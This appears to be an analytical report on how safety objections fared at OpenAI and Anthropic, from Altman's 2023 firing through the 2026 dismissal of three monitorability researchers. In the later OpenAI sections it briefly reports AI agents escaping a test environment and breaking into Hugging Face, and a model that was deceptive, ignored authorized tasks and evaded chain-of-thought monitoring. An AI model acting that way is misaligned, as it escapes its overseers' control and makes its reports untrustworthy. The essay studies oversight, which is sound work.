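| He said the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review | Safety review | False statement |

Three of the six concern what Altman said or failed to say about safety reviews, and none is a claim that a particular model was too dangerous to release. The directors objected that they couldn't rely on the information they needed to judge the danger. Toner testified that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products.

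OpenAI's summary may be right that the directors weren't reacting to a dangerous product, but it gives a poor idea of what the alleged dishonesty was about. If a hospital's board fired its head for wrongly saying that inspectors had approved a new ward, the reason would be dishonesty, but the decision would also be about patient safety, even if no patient had been harmed. Sutskever also linked the alleged dishonesty to safety. 97.9 WEVE reports his testimony that no "grand goal" could be well served by such behavior, and he counted building AGI safely among those goals.

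Murati supplied much of the evidence, but saw her own concerns as a matter of management. The firing was therefore partly safety dissent and partly a quarrel about how Altman ran the company. Toner told the court there was "no one single cause" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

The evidence is strongest for GPT-4 Turbo because Murati testified about what Altman had told her directly. She said under oath that he falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Toner testified that the company released GPT-4 Turbo without that review. Sutskever had included the incident in his memo, but his account adds little because he admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through review or what Altman had wanted, and that he had never asked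 Jason Kwon, whose legal opinion was in question.

Under cross-examination, Altman denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Taylor, who now chairs the board, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors. But Taylor joined after the firing, so his experience doesn't contradict Toner's.

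A reader could also discount Toner's account because, as Fortune (2024) observed, her criticisms taken alone might look like sour grapes from the leader of a failed coup. But Murati's testimony supports her on the main point. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports Murati's complaint that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to the next. Former colleagues told Kevin Roose much the same for his book on the AI labs. Some of his sources may also have testified, so this agreement might be weaker evidence than it appears.

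### How five signatures can become 97

Nearly everyone in a workforce can sign a letter, even 97% of them, without nearly everyone strongly agreeing with it. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why with a threshold model, in which each person joins a collective action once enough others have joined. An employee with a threshold of zero will sign even if no one else has, while one with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 names.

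Employees have good reasons to wait for others to join them before threatening to resign. An employee who makes the threat alone might lose her job and achieve nothing, but a company can't easily punish her and 700 colleagues. Take, as an example, an invented company of 100 people.

| Number of people | Names they need to see first | Total once they sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | 5 | 20 |
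| 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 7 | 90 | 97 |
| 3 | Never sign | 97 |

Only five people would have signed on their own. Seeing those five names is enough for 15 more people to sign, and seeing 20 names is enough for another 30. The letter ends up with 97 names.

Now suppose that two of the first five decide not to sign. The next group needs to see five names but sees only three, so nobody else signs. The other 98 people have the same opinions as before, but an outsider would now see three troublemakers instead of a nearly unanimous staff.

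A job offer can restart the process. Suppose another company promises to hire everyone, and this lowers every threshold above zero by two. The three names are then enough for the group of 15 to sign, and the total rises to 18, 48, 88 and finally 95. Microsoft's offer may have had a similar effect at OpenAI, since it made threatening to leave much less risky.

The model gives every signature equal weight, but employees surely notice when the interim chief executive has signed. Toner thought Murati could have changed the outcome by telling her team that she had helped to prompt the firing. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner felt that Murati had let the board down, and no one can test her claim. Still, the example shows how the choices of one or two prominent people could have changed the outcome.

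Some signers may have disagreed with the letter. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people publicly express a preference that differs from their private one because of how others would react. If 30 of the 97 signers in the example would have voted in a secret ballot to keep the new boss, the letter would look the same.

Kuran argued that this is why revolutions surprise even well-informed people. Something similar may explain Sutskever's misjudgment. A 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article by Keach Hagey reported that he had expected employees to cheer when the board fired Altman. He corrected this under oath, saying he hadn't expected them to "feel strongly either way". He may have misread his colleagues for years, perhaps because few people would praise Altman warmly to a co-founder who was falling out with him. Or he may have been roughly right about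 their feelings on Friday, and they came to feel strongly over the weekend.

Someone who signs 60th may sincerely want everything in the letter and just be afraid to go first, so waiting for others is not in itself preference falsification. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports the safety researcher Rosie Campbell's testimony that she signed only because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. She did want Altman to return, so she wasn't misrepresenting her preference, but her signature wasn't a vote of confidence in him.

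### Why nearly everyone signed

Many employees clearly supported Altman himself. Hundreds joined an online campaign for his return, posting hearts and the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But the three signers who have explained themselves most fully, Murati, Sutskever and Campbell, all gave reasons other than trust in him. They aren't a representative sample, because Altman's critics were more useful to Musk as witnesses than employees who simply liked Altman.

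Not all employees can have supported Altman before the firing. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) reported that some saw his push to build a leading AI business as a betrayal of the mission. So few employees refused to sign the letter calling for his reinstatement that either these critics were a tiny group or many of them signed anyway.

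Witnesses most often said they had feared the company would collapse. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed". Murati described a "catastrophic risk of falling apart". The signers told the board that its handling of the firing had "undermined our mission and company". People prefer to give noble reasons for what they did, so these statements warrant some skepticism. Campbell's is the most convincing because she said she had backed Altman as the lesser evil, which didn't flatter anyone.

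The threatened resignations made this fear more reasonable. On Friday, a safety researcher could have believed that OpenAI would be fine without Altman. By Monday, with hundreds of colleagues threatening to leave, she could see it might not survive. Even if she agreed with the board about Altman, she might sign the letter to save the company from a collapse that the letter was making more likely.

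Employees also had a lot of money at risk. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the firing put the sale in doubt. Heath describes messages in which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, estimated that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The $25 billion averages over $32 million for each of 770 people, although a few early employees must have held far more than most.

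The directors' behavior matched their shareholdings to some extent. The three independent directors owned no shares and voted to fire Altman. Sutskever, whose vested stake was worth about $4 billion, voted with them and then reversed himself. He testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his equity, and his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. But the independent directors didn't work for Altman or share an office with his supporters, so money wasn't the only difference between them and Sutskever.

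The order in which employees signed could help show whether money, loyalty or fear of the company's collapse motivated them. If money was the main reason, employees with large holdings should have signed well before recent hires with almost no equity. If both groups signed equally quickly, loyalty or fear of collapse would be more plausible.

Peer pressure may have led some employees to sign, but it is difficult to document. The posts were public, managers could see who had joined, and the list of signers kept growing. None of the main witnesses said that anyone had forced them to sign. Pressure probably explains the last hundred signatures better than the first hundred, since a missing name is conspicuous only once most people have signed. A 97% result would be remarkable in a secret ballot on any boss, which also suggests that some people signed because everyone else had.

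The board's failure to explain itself strengthened all the other causes. It had a long memo and at least six specific incidents to cite, but gave the staff one sentence about candor. Murati, who knew more than almost anyone, said the process hadn't been transparent or trustworthy. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who wouldn't tell them what he had done.

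The directors may have had reasons for saying so little. Examples could have exposed Murati and Sutskever as their sources, and Sutskever was worried about leaks. He later complained that the board was inexperienced and had received "legal advice that wasn't very good". A fuller explanation on Friday might have kept some early signers from starting the campaign. By Monday it would have helped less, because an employee could believe every charge against Altman and still think the company would collapse without him.

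The board's silence and the fear that OpenAI would collapse are the best-supported explanations for the size of the revolt. Loyalty to Altman probably motivated many who started it. The shares gave nearly everyone another reason to want a quick settlement, but it isn't clear from the testimony how many people would have acted differently without them. 97% of staff could have signed the letter even if most had no special reverence for Altman.

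### The right to give orders and the power to keep a company together

Altman said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. According to California Insider, he pointed out in court that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. The directors kept their legal authority that week, including the power to appoint chief executives, but they couldn't make anyone work for them.

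In Weber's theory, rules alone can secure obedience if people believe in them. OpenAI's employees knew that a nonprofit board controlled their company, but most had probably never seen it overrule anyone. The board gave no notice or explanation when it removed the chief executive, its first major public use of its power. It might have had more credibility if it had already delayed a product or two and explained why.

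Much of Altman's considerable personal authority came from his close relationship with Nadella rather than from charisma. Nadella's company supplied OpenAI's money and computing power and could hire its whole staff. Zilis recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Even a chief executive whom nobody admired would have been difficult to remove with that backing. The crisis is therefore weaker evidence for the power of charisma than it first appears, and it better supports the view that a lab's dependence on one investor can undermine its board.

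Both the directors who fired Altman and the employees who demanded him back cited the mission, so belief in it didn't favor either side. Toner thought the mission could justify losing the company, while Sutskever, who had just voted with her, thought it required saving the company. In Packer's terms, the two were equally willing to challenge their group but disagreed about what would harm it.

Sutskever and Murati took their concerns about Altman to the board, which fired him. Most safety objections never get that far. But Altman was reinstated in less than a week, which shows that acting on an objection has little lasting effect unless the decision can withstand the reaction of the people it affects. Altman's critics had put together a detailed case against him but had done almost nothing to prepare his employees to hear it.

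Altman testified that OpenAI's founders had believed no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). After November 2023, a director would have needed courage to try to remove him again. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire him had left the board, and Campbell worried that the replacements lacked their experience with safety.

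The letter also made it harder for employees to know what their colleagues thought of Altman. Before the firing, an employee with doubts about him could guess that many colleagues shared them. Afterward, she had seen nearly all of them publicly demand his return, and she had probably signed too. She couldn't tell from the list of names how many others had signed for reasons like hers. Campbell didn't explain her own reasons in court until two and a half years later.

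## What became of safety objections at OpenAI after 2023?

After Altman's return, employees who thought OpenAI was taking unacceptable risks could no longer count on a board majority to side with them. They argued with managers over resources, resigned and explained why in public, or worked with outside experts. OpenAI yielded to one objection within days, while others ended with the objector leaving. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much the company would have lost by yielding.

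### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another researcher. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, so the team couldn't do much without it.

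Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do. But OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

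William Saunders, a former member of the team, supported this account in testimony to the US Senate (Saunders, 2024). He said that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get resources, and he blamed industry-wide incentives to develop AI quickly.

In August 2024 Altman described the promise differently. According to NDTV, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as what the company had said the year before. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its supply every year, it would have 1,500 units over four years. A fifth of the starting amount, supplied every year, would come to 80 units, or about 5% of the total, while a fifth of everything would be 300 units. The later version could therefore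 have provided more computing power for safety as a whole, but it did not entitle any particular team to a share.

Leike could cite a published promise, but he had nobody who could enforce it. His co-leader had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, which probably hurt the team's standing with management.

Commercial pressure is still the simpler explanation for the shortage. OpenAI could use the same chips to build and run products that earned money, and Leike complained about products, not about Altman's hold over the staff. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a similar pattern at other technology companies, where executives support a team of idealists, lose interest as commercial incentives take over, and gradually cut its funding. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganization and says its work is now everyone's responsibility. The column's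 examples from Meta and Google are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a company can treat a safety team this way without OpenAI's sense of mission.

### Shares in return for silence

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

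The week Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox agreements that barred former OpenAI employees from criticizing the company and put their vested equity at risk. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the equity provision. Piper then reported on company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the ban on criticism and would not cancel their shares.

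That summer, senators sent OpenAI a letter, published by the U.S. Senate, noting that the company required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and asking whether it did the same. NDTV reported that OpenAI told lawmakers it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees unless both sides had agreed not to criticize each other.

The objectors quickly got nearly everything they wanted. OpenAI gave up very little by agreeing. The company said it had never used the power it was giving up, and the change didn't delay any products. The publicity was also bad for hiring. Every employee with shares had a personal reason to want the terms gone, so staff didn't need a strong sense of mission to be angry about them.

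The agreements also make it harder to compare dissent before and after 2024. Someone who left quietly in 2022 may have had serious concerns and a large financial reason to keep them private. Some of the later increase in public criticism may therefore have happened only because former employees were free to speak.

Current employees still faced limits on what they could publish. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and about the growing influence of communications staff. When Brundage left that October, he complained of tightening limits on what he could say in published research, according to Fortune (2024). Both men had already decided to leave, and a company has ordinary reasons to control what its researchers publish, such as the risk of helping competitors. But colleagues thanked Brundage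 for his willingness to raise concerns, so objecting in a meeting seems to have been easier than objecting in print.

### Teams that closed and people who moved

Between 2024 and 2026 OpenAI closed or reorganized several teams whose names suggested safety.

| Team | Its work | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
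| AGI Readiness | Advising on how ready the company and the world were for AGI | OpenAI closed it in October 2024, when Brundage left |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI closed it in early 2026 and moved its seven members |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from new models | The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split it up, which OpenAI denies |

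OpenAI's safety leaders also changed often. Gizmodo compared the job to playing drums in Spinal Tap, the fictional band whose drummers keep dying. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* lists Lilian Weng, a head of safety who left in November 2024, and John Schulman, who led alignment work before moving to Anthropic. Turnover can weaken objections even when nobody leaves in anger, because each new head has to learn whom to persuade and how. But these accounts cover only well-known people in safety roles. Without the turnover rate for other senior staff, we can't tell whether safety leaders left unusually fast.

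The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is weaker evidence about safety than the team's name suggests. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a team created in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, though Gizmodo took it to be Superalignment's successor. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist. There is no public sign that its members had raised an objection the company wanted to stop hearing, and a team of seven is easy to reassign for many reasons.

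The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is partly about words. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both descriptions could be accurate, depending on whether people with separate leaders under one executive still count as a team.

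For an employee with an alarming test result, it matters more who will hear about it. Specialists on one team can compare results and go to the company's leaders together. If they work in separate groups, Jain may be the only person who sees everything, and much depends on her judgment and influence. But she is a safety executive, so under the new arrangement the specialists don't report only to people who sell products. OpenAI called the change streamlining before its stock market listing, which is consistent with either commercial pressure or an ordinary reorganization at a large company.

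### An executive who opposed erotica

In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a top safety executive after she opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to KFGO, the company said it had fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The same week, a researcher resigned over ChatGPT's new advertising, which she thought could manipulate users.

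The public evidence is not enough to decide between the company's account and the executive's. A dismissal that follows an objection is consistent with retaliation, but objecting to risky products is part of a safety executive's job, so almost any dismissal of one will follow an objection. It would help to know who made the complaint against her, when, and whether that person had any stake in the product.

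If OpenAI did retaliate, money is a more likely motive than mission. Erotica and advertising can both bring in revenue, but their only obvious connection to making AGI safe is that the revenue could fund the research. Altman's personal authority isn't needed to explain retaliation either. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that at least four prominent people had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI within a week, although their reasons varied. The three companies have very different leaders but are competing in the same expensive race.

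### The researchers who talked to the auditors

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026. Their case is more complicated because it involved outside experts and confidential information. All three had worked on AI safety for years before joining OpenAI.

One of their main concerns was "chain-of-thought monitorability". Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other software can check that text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. This stops working if a model reasons in a form that nobody can read. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a cross-industry paper calling this kind of monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. At OpenAI, Korbak helped investigate why monitorability had fallen in the company's Astra models.

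In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. In questions the U.S. Senate (2026) published that September, a senator asked OpenAI why it had deployed Astra only weeks after catching its agents, even though it had acknowledged that the model would be harder to monitor and more likely to evade monitoring.

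Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. The term became popular through a petition, Pacing the Frontier, that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

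Balesni, Wang and Korbak all criticized the industry openly. On September 10, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Wang warned about the danger of rushing to build AI that improves itself. On September 11, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). OpenAI fired all three about three weeks later.

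### The charge, the letter and the reply

OpenAI confirmed the firings on October 1. It said an investigation had found that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and that some of the violations involved an outside organization that evaluates AI models. On October 8 the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. In the letter and in separate posts, they described and responded to the reasons they had heard for the firings.

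| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |

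Korbak said he was told the reason for his firing in a meeting with the head of safety and received nothing in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The researchers also denied leaking information for a September 1 article about less monitorable designs in The Information, a technology site. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

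Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They argued that if employees could be fired in October for conduct that had been normal in September, nobody at the company could tell what was allowed. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to avoid changes that would make its models even harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

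OpenAI said it agreed with the three fired safety researchers about almost everything, but it disputed their account of why it had fired them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" endorsed the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". In a public statement on October 9, the company called the researchers' conduct a significant breach of trust. It added that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

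OpenAI told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. But it did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken and how it protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). METR declined to comment. On October 23, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reported that OpenAI still cited violations and the researchers still said they had been doing their jobs.

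### Retaliation or information security

Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. He said he believed these warnings were the real reason he was fired, according to 机器之心's *被OpenAI解雇后，三名安全研究员联名公开信曝光内幕* (2026). Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Criticism alone doesn't explain why OpenAI chose these three. Hundreds of its employees had signed the petition, and there has been no report of a wider purge. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said publicly that monitorability was fragile and getting worse. Korbak and Balesni differed from most other internal critics in working extensively with people outside the company, so OpenAI's wish to control information better explains their dismissal.

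The dismissals could still do harm, because a company can weaken outside oversight even when it enforces its secrecy rules sincerely. OpenAI loses little when an employee posts that AI may kill everyone, since several AI executives have said similar things. It has more to lose when an employee gives an auditor embarrassing facts or helps rival companies agree not to use a design that OpenAI may want.

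OpenAI also has secrets to protect, since competitors would like to know how its newest models work and somebody had recently leaked information about them. The researchers' own wording is consistent with a good-faith breach of the rules. They wrote that Korbak "made every effort" to follow policies that the company was still developing, and that Balesni acted on the "understanding" that senior people supported his work, but neither phrase means that the two had written permission.

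Wang's case is different because the reason she reported for her dismissal had nothing to do with outside evaluators. If her account is complete, dismissal was a severe response to a mistake she had reported herself. Records should exist in this case showing when she asked the IT department to remove her access, how many of the executive's messages she opened, and how quickly she reported the mistake. OpenAI could show them to an independent reviewer without making them public. The reviewer could also check whether the company had fired employees with no history of safety criticism for similar mistakes.

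In an earlier case much like Balesni's and Korbak's, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* relays his account, in which he had sent board members a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI said it had fired him for leaking and denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. He said the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comments, after removing sensitive material. More than two years later, employees and the company still disagreed about what staff could share with outside safety researchers.

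Devotion to the mission doesn't seem to have kept the three quiet. They wrote that the mission had been "central to our lives", and they ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan employees had posted in 2023 to support Altman's return. This fits Packer's theory that committed members object when they think the group is harming itself.

Charismatic authority explains much less. Korbak said he heard the news from the head of safety, and Altman's role in the decision is unknown. In Weber's terms, this was closer to a conflict between custom and rules. The researchers appealed to norms that had governed OpenAI's work with outsiders since its early days, while the company appealed to established procedures. Routinization can bring clear rules, but the researchers say they lacked them and lost their jobs before they could answer some of the allegations.

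Whichever side is right, the firings could discourage other employees from sharing documents with outside groups such as METR. Suppose an engineer was about to send METR a useful document when she saw a security guard escort out a colleague who thought he was allowed to do the same. She may send less, or wait for a lawyer's approval. She could still post her opinions about AI risk as freely as before, so anyone who judged OpenAI's openness by its employees' social media posts would miss the change.

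So far the evidence for this effect comes mostly from the researchers, who have left OpenAI and have an obvious grievance. Kokotajlo had complained of a chilling effect two years earlier, which suggests the old culture may have been less open than the researchers remember, at least for people who wanted to publish.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days before news of the firings broke, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *The Straits Times* reported that the company considered the model unreliable and had found it often ignored instructions. According to Reuters, Jain said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble sticking to authorized tasks.

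This is the best evidence that a safety concern can change an expensive decision at OpenAI. The company held back the model even though it had planned an October release, faced strong competitors, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so money and the race between labs don't always decide the outcome. The decision came six weeks after the report that OpenAI had broken up Preparedness, so Jain's staff could evidently still influence a launch after the reorganization.

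However, OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to wait. Customers would have complained about a model that ignores instructions, and another security incident would have been very damaging while regulators were investigating the company. OpenAI also had an alternative to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it launched on September 29 at a fifth of Astra's price.

It is also unclear whether anyone had to change a leader's mind. Executives acted on bad test results, but they and the people who ran the tests may have agreed from the start. A model that did everything customers wanted but was difficult to monitor would better test whether executives heed safety objections. OpenAI seems to have faced roughly that situation with an earlier version of Astra, which it released.

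OpenAI tolerates a lot of open criticism. Many large companies would have fired Korbak for his September 11 post alone, and the researchers wrote in their letter that they felt able to "disagree openly" until the firings. Employees often seem able to raise concerns, but it is much less certain that leaders will act on them.

On September 12, Altman promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, which may be another success for staff who wanted more scrutiny. The promise came after the petition, but also after the Hugging Face break-in, a similar move by Anthropic and a great deal of public alarm. Any of these might have been enough to prompt it. Korbak and his colleagues feared that their dismissal would become an excuse for breaking the promise, but OpenAI said it would keep it.

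### Objections that leave no public record

The public record of dissent at OpenAI consists mostly of objections that failed, because resignations and firings make news and objections that managers accept usually don't. If an engineer persuades her manager to run another month of tests, no journalist is likely to hear about it, and she has no reason to write an open letter.

Judging labs by their public resignations can make one that listens to safety objections look worse than one that doesn't. Suppose employees at one lab raise 100 objections in a year. Managers accept 60, and one in ten of the people whose objections they reject resigns publicly, so outsiders see four resignations. At a second lab, employees are more afraid to speak and raise only 20 objections. Managers reject all of them, and again one in ten objectors resigns publicly. Outsiders see two resignations and may conclude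 that the second lab has the healthier culture.

The missing cases don't all reflect well on OpenAI, though. Some employees will have dropped an objection after one discouraging conversation, and others will never have raised one. A confidential log of objections and their outcomes, open to an outside reviewer, would capture objections that succeeded and some that were dropped, but not concerns that employees never raised.

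Even the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra became public partly because OpenAI had already planned to release it. If researchers had persuaded the company a year earlier not to train such a model, probably nobody outside OpenAI would have known.

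## How does dissent work at Anthropic, where safety is the mission?

Dario Amodei and his co-founders quit OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021 and have presented it ever since as the more safety-minded company, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted. An employee who warns of catastrophe is therefore repeating what her chief executive says in public. This makes the worry easy to express, but the people she has to persuade already share it and have an argument for going ahead anyway.

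### The case for being at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described how he arrived at that argument. After joining the field in 2014, he asked himself whether he should work on AI at all. He decided that the danger depended on how carefully people built the technology, and that since several groups could build powerful AI, adding a careful one could lower the risk for everybody.

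Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and its analyses of risk help the public and governments oversee the industry. Its responsible practices attract talented people, which gives rivals a reason to adopt the same practices. When someone accepts a job because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

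Anthropic passes Amodei's test if the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be without the company. Leading the field lets Anthropic pull others upward more strongly, but Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which counts against the company.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 20% if Anthropic didn't exist, and that its good example alone would reduce this to 15%. Its progress also makes rivals hurry. If the hurry raises the remaining risk by a fifth, the total is 18%, and Anthropic has still helped. If the hurry raises it by half, the total is 22.5%, and the world would be safer without the company. The two effects cancel out at an increase of one third. Nobody can observe the world without Anthropic, so people who agree about how dangerous the technology is can still disagree about whether the company makes a catastrophe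 more or less likely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the bargain is a bad one. He believes Anthropic leads its rivals both in improving safety practices and in racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate for superintelligence. He also points out that Amodei admits a company can improve its rivals' conduct without being ahead of them, which weakens the case for leading.

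Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the recruiting story. Candidates need to show that they fit Anthropic's culture, so some may praise a practice because they expect the company to like hearing it. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice.

### Why danger alone doesn't win the argument

By Amodei's own standard, Anthropic has no reason to exist unless it is unusually careful. An employee who discovers a skipped test or a security hole can therefore present her objection as a defense of the company. Packer's normative conflict model predicts that devoted staff will object when they think the company is harming its purpose.

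It is much harder to object to the company's direction. If an engineer says the next model will be dangerous, a manager can reply that a rival's model will be just as dangerous and have weaker safeguards. If she says the company is moving too fast, he can say that a slower Anthropic would have less influence on everyone else. If she says nobody knows how to control superintelligence, he can say that this is why people who admit it should be working on the problem. Any of these replies might be correct. But new evidence of danger supports both stopping and having a careful lab at the frontier, so it can't settle the disagreement.

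To win, she would have to show that Anthropic speeds up its rivals more than it improves them, or that nobody can build AI safely. She probably has no good data on the first point. On the second, Amodei has written that if the company came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". That promise is important but vague, because a person can think safe AI is possible but unlikely. He did not say what evidence would change his mind.

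He also has a lot of influence over how the company weighs such evidence. Some employees credit him with unusual foresight, though others joke about his "vision quests". An employee who thinks he predicts the future of AI better than she does has a reason to defer to him on questions that nobody can check.

### The end of a promise to pause

Anthropic used to have a rule that made some of these arguments unnecessary. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and earlier versions committed the company to pause if the safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that unilateral commitment, reasoning that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on.

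This applies the company's founding argument to its own rules. The reasoning may well be sound, since a pause that hands the lead to a reckless competitor could do harm. But the change weakened objectors' position. Under the old policy, an employee could point to a threshold and a missing safeguard and say that the company had promised to stop, but now she has to convince its leaders that stopping would be wise given what competitors are doing. Weber expected movements to replace a leader's judgment with rules as they matured. Anthropic moved some way in the opposite direction, even though it had grown to thousands of employees.

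It is harder to establish how staff reacted. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that same month, but he announced his resignation before the company published the new policy, so his departure is poor evidence of a protest against the policy.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of recklessly rushing to build AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". He was also giving up AI work.

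In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the researcher considered the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it faced, though he didn't call it fake. The researcher argued that his peers could see the hazards but continued because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

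paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a programmer's blog, quotes more of what he wrote. He claimed that executives choose sensible-sounding language for the press but "express fear privately". He thought a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". At Anthropic, by his account, "the stakes are well-understood", but people believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so they must build the technology themselves.

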